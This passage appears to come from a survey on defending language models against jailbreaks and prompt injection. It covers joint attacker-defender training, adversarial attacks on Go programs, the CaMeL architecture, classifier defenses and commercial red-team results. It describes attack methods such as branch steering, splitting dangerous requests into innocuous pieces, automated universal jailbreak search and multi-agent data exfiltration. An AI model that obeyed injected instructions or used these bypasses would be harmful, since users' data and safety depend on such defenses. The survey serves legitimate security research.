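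*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the protected model unchanged and puts a classifier in front of it that lets apparently safe requests through. For other requests, a small guard model writes a replacement prompt that summarizes the task, points out the risks and explains how to answer safely. Another LLM scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard gets its earlier failures as input and tries again. Training compares good and bad replacement prompts and makes the guard more likely to write the good ones.

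Li and colleagues call their training co-evolution, but they generated the attacks for it by running two existing methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, on 80 requests against one model. AutoDAN-Turbo collects new strategies as it runs, but its underlying model doesn't learn. When the researchers later ran it against four protected models, with up to 20 iterations per request, it succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defense.

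The guard had trained on attacks from the same method, so another method might work better against it. The classifier is also an obvious target, because any harmful request it accepts goes to the unprotected model.

### How joint training can go in circles

Attacker and defender can both keep adapting without either making lasting progress. In an invented example, attackers have three strategies: posing as an administrator, hiding a request in routine paperwork, and building up to it over several messages. The developer can choose among four defenses, with these attack success rates:

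| | Administrator | Paperwork | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Defense 2 | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Defense 3 | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Defense 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The developer starts with Defense 1, and attackers pose as administrators. Training only on that attack leads to Defense 2, so the attackers switch to paperwork. The developer moves to Defense 3, and the attackers switch to gradual requests. Each patch cuts the latest attack's success rate from 60% to zero, but the third patch returns the developer to Defense 1. The developer never chooses Defense 4, because some other defense always does better against the latest attack.

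Now suppose the developer keeps all past attacks in the training data and weights them equally. After the first two attacks, Defense 3 has the lowest average attack success rate, at 15%. After the developer adds the gradual attack, the first three defenses all average 30% and Defense 4 averages 20%. The developer therefore chooses Defense 4, and none of the three attacks succeeds against it more than 20% of the time.

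In a neural network, the cycle comes from forgetting. Training on new attacks changes some of the parameters that helped the model resist old ones. Forgetting may also explain some regressions in commercial models, such as one reported in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), where the success rate of one-shot persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% against Claude Fable 5 to 7.63% against its next point release.

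Attackers benefit from a variety of opponents too. When OpenAI's researchers trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, according to *GPT-Red*. Training against many defenders rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weaknesses. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work on the others.

CoDeL is partly protected against cycling. It keeps its search tree between rounds, and the second term of its formula sends the search back to neglected branches, so an old attack can return if the defender no longer resists it. But CoDeL's defender trains on newly found attacks, and AdvGRPO's defender trains only against the current attacker. Even a full archive of past opponents would cover only strategies already found.

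### Nine rounds of hardening in Go

Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when a defender doesn't forget. Defending is easier in Go than in language because the rules determine who has won, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't have to make a program worse at ordinary play.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo didn't detect the threat. People can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

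Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, hardened KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it. The defender's training data included games from all earlier rounds, and the final defender beat every earlier attacker.

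The final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and Tseng and colleagues measure this search in visits. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games even when the final defender used 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

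Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker, starting from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. It never played the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's computation, it learned to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. This attacker and all those from the nine rounds used rings of stones. The defender had learned to handle particular versions of the ring attack but not to recognize the attack in general.

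KataGo's developer went through a similar cycle. In December 2022, he began adding positions based on the ring attack to the program's training. By the end of 2023, KataGo resisted the original attacker, but a retrained version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024. A new ring attacker then won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

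Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, and a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it.

In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took comparatively little computation, so faster ways to produce varied attacks might help. They also suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still learning to exploit them.

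Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the final version of their paper, published in April 2025. Nobody appears to have published a retest of hardened Go programs since then. Tseng's team expects robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. That is plausible, but LLMs have one advantage over KataGo, because developers can train them to check each action against the user's request, a rule that covers many attacks at once. KataGo had to learn from the outcomes of games that rings were dangerous.

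### A new attacker against a frozen defender

Success during joint training shows only that the defender can beat the attacker it trained with. A more decisive test has five steps:

1. Freeze the finished defender, including its prompts and detectors.
2. Train a new attacker from scratch against it, using a model that took no part in the defender's training.
3. State how many queries and how much computation the attacker gets, and what it knows about the defense.
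4. Train another attacker against the original model with the same budget.
5. Report both success rates, along with the defender's utility.

Testing whether a defense generalizes requires measuring new attacks on the new defense, made with comparable effort. The papers on joint training meet this standard to different degrees.

| Defender | Attack on the finished version | Success rate | Main gap in the test |
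|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened KataGo | Fresh attacker, under 5% of the defender's computation | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | Attacker began from an early checkpoint, not from zero |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, with repeated queries | Under 4% | Attacker had trained only on older models |
| AdvGame | PAIR, TAP and GCG | 7.2% to 25.3% | No newly trained attacker |
| EvoDefense | AutoDAN-Turbo, up to 20 iterations | 5.6% to 11.3% | Same method used in training |
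| CoDeL | AutoDojo and ASPI | 8.1% and 12.4% | No stated budget |
| AdvGRPO | None | – | Static tests only |

Only the Go paper, by Tseng and colleagues, essentially qualifies as a test. Its defender failed at 512 visits, well above the threshold for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues consider their attacker's starting point comparable to a randomly initialized attacker that had first learned to beat a public version of KataGo.

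The result for GPT-5.6 is a partial pass. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, but it had not learned from many games against GPT-5.6. Such training might raise its success rate considerably.

Among LLM defenses, SecOPD comes closest to meeting the standard, since its developers tested it against newly trained PISmith attackers. It resisted them well despite training mostly on fixed injections, so a defender can do well on such a test without joint training. None of these papers compares SecOPD with a jointly trained defender by giving a new attacker the same budget against each, which would show whether the extra rounds are worthwhile.

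Even a defender that beats a fresh attacker may still be vulnerable. In Go, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, but the ninth-round attacker won 42% when the same defender searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also think three of the intermediate defenders looked strong only because their attackers got stuck during training. Although one successful attacker proves a weakness, a failed attacker may have failed only because of where its training started. Testers should therefore train several attackers from different starting points and also test against the most experienced attacker available.

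## Defenses that do not depend on recognizing the attack

Training against stronger attackers can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Defenders can instead assume that some attack will fool the model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. He quotes a design rule that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action. If a system follows that rule, its developers don't need to patch it each time attackers find a new wording.

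### An output filter that leaked nothing

The simplest limit is a program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, by the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested one in April 2026 on a chatbot with three credentials in its system prompt. An attacker LLM sent up to 500 batches of ten messages, refining its best attempts between batches using a library of more than 40 strategies. The paper calls these batches rounds, but the defense never changed between them.

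Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed almost completely. A rule against revealing credentials lasted 49 batches, markers around the user's text lasted 84, telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user lasted 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted 277. An input filter, which didn't rely on the chatbot's obedience, failed after 39 batches. The defenses leaked almost nothing for a long time, then nearly everything in a single batch. A tester who stopped after 25 batches would have thought the longest-lasting defense almost perfect.

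The output filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of the system prompt. It leaked nothing in three campaigns of 5,000 attacks each, and neither did a combination of all the defenses in three more. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for all six campaigns, but six campaigns of 5,000 make 30,000.)

This result is weaker than it looks, because the program that scored the attacks searched for the same thing as the filter. The filter therefore blocked practically any answer that would have counted as a leak. If the model had spelled out a credential letter by letter or put it in a simple code, the answer could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Their attacker also had no reason to try such disguises, since a disguised credential scored zero.

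At SaTML 2024, by contrast, attackers broke every defense, including those with filters guarding a six-character secret. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | SaTML 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter checked | Whatever each team could program in 512 characters, with access to the secret | Exact pieces of the system prompt |
| Attackers | Human teams with unlimited practice | One LLM, 5,000 attacks per campaign |
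| Attacker messages per chat | One or more | One |
| What attackers knew | The form of the secret and the kinds of filter allowed | That the prompt probably held credentials |
| What counted as a leak | The attacker submitted the right secret | The text appeared word for word in the answer |
| Secret in disguised form | Counted, once decoded | Not counted |

The last two rows resolve most of the apparent conflict. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues ran, an attacker could win by getting the model to disguise the secret and then decoding it. Swept AI's researchers argue that filtering outputs is easier than filtering inputs because the filter only has to look for a few known secrets. That is true of exact copies, but a model can write the same secret in many ways. A fairer test of the April filter would let the attacker submit guesses, as the SaTML contest did.

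The same researchers also recommend keeping credentials out of the prompt. If a separate program holds the credential and uses it on the model's behalf, the model can't reveal it in any encoding.

### Taking away permissions

A developer can also restrict what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of when this works. In one example, an assistant looks up the user's account number and then summarizes an email. If it can also fetch web pages, an injection in the email can make it send the account number to the attacker in a web address. If a program disables fetching when the assistant opens the email, the model may still obey the injection, but the request fails.

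Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. He proves that injections add no leaks if the program permanently disables every tool they could call by the time the first untrusted text arrives. The proof holds for any wording, even with a model that obeys every injection. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret, and that the attacker can't time the assistant's actions. It doesn't cover harm without a leak, such as deleted files.

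Small differences in design can let an attack through. If the program disables sending only after the assistant has read the email, an injection in that email can make the assistant send a message before sending is disabled. If the user approves the use of a tool but not the exact message, an injected message can be sent under that approval.

The guarantee may also make the assistant less useful. For example, the assistant can't answer an email once it has lost the ability to send, and the theorem doesn't cover this loss of usefulness.

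Progent (2025) uses finer rules about which tools the assistant may call and with what inputs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but an LLM writes them and can loosen them during a task. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked that LLM by presenting the harmful action as something the user had already authorized. On a small Qwen model, standard injections succeeded in 25.8% of test cases without Progent. With Progent, standard injections succeeded in 4.2% and the new attack in 2.6%.

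This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the disguise probably also made the assistant less likely to obey, and Narisetty and colleagues tried only one such attack. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) lets an assistant use untrusted data without letting that data decide what the assistant does. Debenedetti, the first author of the SaTML paper, and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two LLMs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, and their example of sending Bob a meeting time shows how they fit together:

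1. The privileged LLM sees the user's request but not the team's chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined LLM reads the chat and returns an address. It has no tools and can't give instructions to the privileged LLM.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
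5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function that someone has written in advance) checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

If the chat contains an injection telling the assistant to forward private files, the quarantined LLM may obey, but it can only return a wrong address. The program has no step that forwards files, so none leave. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. This protection applies equally to known and future attacks.

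A separate problem is that Bob's message could go to the attacker's address, and only a policy can stop that. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, which completed 84%. Later tests found much larger losses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The margins of error are wide with so few tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop.

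CaMeL does worst when the assistant can't know the next step in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 such tasks. In one, the assistant might learn from a web page that it must log in before it can pay. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, while GPT-4o without a defense completed 53.3%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but the same would be true of an assistant that did nothing. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, which may be why CaMeL's original results showed only a small drop in task completion.

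Better models lose less utility under CaMeL because they write better programs. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to foresee what might appear on the screen, so its programs average about 40 branches. On 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, the isolated version succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

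### Attacks that survive the separation

Foerster and colleagues also found attacks that stay within the program. Many of their programs include a step for closing a cookie notice. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. It gives the attacker far less power than a successful injection usually does, because the harmful action has to fit a step the planner wrote. They ran these tests without policies, which are hard to write for a click at a point on the screen.

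Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them. The coordinator copied text from the database into its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. An injection in the database then made the notification agent email job applicants' details to an outsider.

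Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate per test case was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defense, so multi-CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it than the 0.0% result.

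Other weaknesses come from how CaMeL tracks secrets. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. An injection can't add this code, but the planner could write it by accident. CaMeL's retry loop can also leak a secret one bit at a time by revealing whether a policy blocked each attempt.

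CaMeL has a strict mode that closes some indirect leaks, but *PolicySniff* (2026) describes a leak that the interpreter cannot prevent. Someone who shares a graphics processor with the assistant can infer something about its policies by timing their own work.

Garby and colleagues built an assistant called Randori on a programming language with tracking rules, which they proved sound using a proof checker. Randori first runs each program in a simulated environment, so that error messages from real data can't influence how it rewrites the program. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, it completed 75% of the banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the assistant to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori can block this attack by refusing to act on untrusted files, but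 then it also can't do the task when nobody has tampered with the file.

*CaMeLoT* addresses a different limitation by checking the whole program before any tool runs. For example, it can reject a program that might disconnect a computer without approval and show the planner the sequence of steps that breaks the rule.

Copying only part of CaMeL may not help much. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a simplified gate that checked an agent's shell commands against a policy based on the user's request. The gate produced no clear drop in attacks on five models, though this result doesn't apply to the full CaMeL system.

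Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested defenses of this kind mostly on static attacks. CaMeL's structural guarantee doesn't depend on such tests, but its policies, labels and software need testing by adaptive attackers.

### Why layers may fail together

Developers often combine several defenses in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss

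0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in 1,000. Without independence, the calculation has to use the share of attacks that beat the second layer among those that have already beaten the first, and so on. That share may be close to 100%.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks look like ordinary office correspondence and get past all three defense layers. Each layer also misses 80 of the other 980, independently of the other layers. Each layer's failure rate is still 10%, but now about 20.5 attacks get through all three, about twenty times as many as before. Once attackers notice which attacks work, they can send only that kind, and nearly every attack succeeds.

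Foerster and colleagues saw layers of defense fail together. They added one check that compared the model's reading of the screen with the web page's code, and another that used a second vision model to confirm the click. They got past both by altering the pixels of an advertisement.

Layering defenses can still help. In the April 2026 evaluation, each defense other than the output filter failed within 277 batches when used alone. Combined without the output filter, they leaked only small fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks and never an exact credential. But this was a single campaign, and disguised credentials were again not counted as leaks.

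A detector adds more to a system like CaMeL than to another detector, because layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail independently. An email that gets past every detector still can't add a step to a CaMeL program. In the banking tests, Garby and colleagues judged that 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack needed an action that the assistant's program would normally never contain.

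### Where guarantees are possible

A defense can guarantee against a harmful outcome only if a program can identify that outcome without understanding the text, and a trusted person's request determines what is allowed. An assistant that summarizes emails meets both conditions if the harm is sending data to strangers, as does an assistant that pays only suppliers on a fixed list.

The second condition fails when the choice of action has to depend on untrusted text, as when a user asks the assistant to add any meeting invitations in their inbox to the calendar. The assistant can ask the user to confirm each action, but users tire of confirming, and an attacker can try to fool them too. The first condition fails when the harm is in the text itself. An injection can make a summary misleading without triggering any action, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this from what the system protects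 against.

Neither condition holds for harmful advice. The user is the attacker, and the danger is in the answer's meaning, which a model can express in too many ways to list. A list of permissions can't separate an explanation of how a poison works from instructions for using it. A company that wants its chatbot to discuss chemistry but not help poisoners has to rely on training and detectors and keep patching them.

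## Commercial models hardened again and again

Companies that rely on training and detectors have to keep patching them, so their products go through more rounds than any contest. But the results are harder to interpret, because between two releases a company may retrain its model on new attacks, switch to a newer base model, add detectors and ban some attackers' accounts. A single success rate reflects all of these changes, and the company often measures it itself.

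### Three versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users send to its Claude models and what the models write back. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the constitution) and has an LLM generate examples of both. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on almost any harmful request. Someone trying to build a chemical weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use.

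Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers two versions. In the first bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got it to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

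The two tests took a similar number of hours but had different participants and rules, so they don't prove that the practical version was weaker. Still, some of the prototype's resistance probably came from refusing so much. Tests with machine-written attacks gave little sign that people would break the new version within days.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version. The older output detector read the model's answer without the user's question. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to disguise its answer, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. The new "exchange classifier" reads the question and answer together. To save computing power, Anthropic's researchers then added a lightweight detector that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final system, the lightweight detector is a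 linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity.

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first detector | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probes | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

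In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers could write new attacks for each system, so the falling rate of serious weaknesses is evidence of generalization. That evidence is limited, because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, above the previous generation's rate. The reduction in computing power is much more certain. If the previous generation in the table is the one that added 23.7% to computing power use, the final system adds less than 1%.

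### How long experts need to break a model

Anthropic organized all of those tests on its own product. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides outside evidence by measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government, this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours, for models released about six months apart.

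The experts wrote new attacks for each model, so the increase in hours can't come from blocking a list of old attacks. The hours are an approximate measure because they depend on how quickly a few skilled people happened to find one technique. The experts had also gained practice by the time they attacked the newer model, so the increase may understate how much the patches helped.

Most of the improvement was in a few areas. Davies reports that experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. He also found that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Every system the institute tested still had at least one universal jailbreak.

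Developers seem to have become better at defending the areas they prioritize. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable base models are unlikely to account for most of the gain. A newer model can do worse outside the priority areas. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the model handled 94.7% of single harmful requests safely with no system prompt or added detectors, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, Fable 5.1 reached 99.5%.

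Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It worked on Constitutional Classifiers and on the detector that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback it uses is whether the detector flagged each attempt. It gradually changes the attack and keeps the changes that get slightly harder material past the detector.

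Searching for a jailbreak sets off many flags. A company that checks each conversation separately may miss the finished jailbreak, but it could notice the earlier failed attempts and close the account. Account bans may therefore protect a product from attacks that its detectors can't stop, although an attacker can get around them by spreading the attempts over many accounts or buying a finished jailbreak from someone else. The success rates given here don't reflect bans, because contests and contracted tests let attackers keep trying.

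### A patch for one jailbreak

Claude Fable 5 went through a much faster round. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model on June 9. When its detectors flag a request on certain risky topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the detectors to be cautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. (Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards removed, for approved users.)

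Three days later, Anthropic suspended access because of US export controls prompted by a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned about three weeks later with a new detector that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the detector handles others.

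Tests of the original Fable 5 had already found that it remained vulnerable mainly to attackers who adapt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked on either model. Most successful attacks came from programs that rewrote a request after each refusal, and these successes usually took one or two rewrites.

By September, Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and hired outside testers to look for ways to get the model to help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, however, its testers got around the detectors by splitting a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but a weaker model had to supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic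 expects that the weaker model could have produced similar results alone, but doesn't report testing this.

This method is hard to patch because no single conversation contains an obviously harmful request. A stricter detector would have to block requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing bugs or explaining a class of vulnerability.

Anthropic's own automated attacker got similar results against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It could make up to 400 calls per session and return to an earlier point in the conversation when the detectors blocked it. Fable 5.1 interfered much less with defensive programming than Fable 5 did, though it still blocked more of this harmless work than Opus 5. As in Amazon's tournaments, much of the improvement between rounds was in utility.

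### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, provides the longest series of outside tests for prompt injection. In its 2025 agent challenge, participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 succeeded and that every model failed in every category of attack. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 1.47% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

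The Decoder also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, but the totals imply about 3.4%. The higher figure must come from weighting the attempts differently, so it isn't comparable with the totals from other contests.

Contestants often found attacks that worked on more than one model. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share of attacks that transferred at 15% to 50%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but that the reverse was rare.

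A benchmark built from fixed attacks can become too easy. Gray Swan turned the best attacks from the 2025 challenge into a fixed test called ART. As developers hardened their models, attacks written for weaker models stopped working. Anthropic dropped ART from its reports in mid-2026 because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Those scores didn't mean that new attacks would be hard to write.

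Gray Swan had meanwhile run another contest with harder goals. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* explains that users usually see only an agent's final answer, so they may not notice an attack if the answer looks normal. Participants again broke every model. Because the goals differed, we can't tell from the two contests alone how much models had improved.

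A new benchmark that Gray Swan built from its recent contests gives a better comparison. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, then replayed them against a range of models. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic published the results in July and September 2026, except the July figure for Fable 5, which The Decoder took from an Anthropic chart.

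| Model | July attack set | September attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

Within each column, Claude's newer versions do better than older ones. But attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 5 succeed more than twice as often in the September column. The September set had 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, so the added attacks were probably stronger. In September, the older Opus 4.8 also answered whenever a detector flagged a request. Anthropic says this made no difference to robustness on the benchmark, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered.

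These are all transfer attacks. Anthropic's September report covers only models that contestants had not attacked directly, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore probably understates how often the same people would succeed if they attacked it directly.

### Repeated hardening at Google and OpenAI

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini as part of its development process. Google also used attacks of this kind to train Gemini 2.5. Its researchers warned that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

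Outside Google's own evaluation, that training offered little protection against a persistent attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search broke every task they tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues' stronger swarm attack broke only 34% of tasks on Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026. Google had changed both the base model and the training by then, so the improvement can't be credited to either one.

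OpenAI follows a similar cycle for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which an LLM can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to find injections before outsiders do. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks this attacker finds. According to ITPro, OpenAI gives priority to attacks that still beat the current agent. In December 2025, this process found a new class of attacks, and TechInformed reports that OpenAI responded by releasing a retrained model with tighter safeguards.

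This cycle gives the defender some advantage, since OpenAI can try millions of attacks on its own agent without risk to users. But the patch covers the kinds of attack that the company's own attacker can find. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red, the automated attacker whose attacks OpenAI had used to train it. But on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks that people had written for other models, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is that training on an automated attacker's methods carried over poorly to human-written attacks. GPT-5.5 may also have had enough similar training that another round made little difference. The comparison comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. It covers the models as sold to the public, with whatever extra safeguards OpenAI had switched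 on.

### New models or new detectors?

For its July 2026 results on Opus 5, Anthropic tested the old and new models with and without added detectors, which separates the effect of the new model from that of the detectors. Anthropic tested coding and computer use (in which the agent operates a screen) with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and tested browser use with attacks by professional testers. The rates are per attempt, meaning per run of a scenario. The models could reason before acting.

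| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with detectors | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

Replacing the model cut the success rate by about 90% in all three settings. The effect of detectors varied much more. Adding them to Opus 4.8 cut successful attacks by 28% in computer use, 70% in coding and more than 99% in the browser. In all three settings, detectors examined what the agent read. The browser also had a second detector that checked each action the agent was about to take and blocked dangerous ones, which may explain the larger reduction there.

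The improvement between models could come from a better base model or from better training against injections. General capability is an unlikely explanation, because in the same tests, browser attacks without detectors succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. To isolate the effect of training, Anthropic would have to train the same base model with and without the new attack data, as Meta SecAlign's developers did.

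More robust models may also refuse more legitimate requests, which these tables don't show. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injections better than its predecessor and refuses malicious programming requests more often, but also refuses more legitimate ones. In the July tests, it helped with 91.6% of permitted security requests, while Opus 5 helped with 99.8%. Resisting injections and refusing malicious users require different skills, so training against injections did not necessarily cause the extra refusals.

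In August 2026, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, based on the 0% result across 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. According to Anthropic's September report, testers first developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models, so no attacker had adapted to Opus 5 or its detectors.

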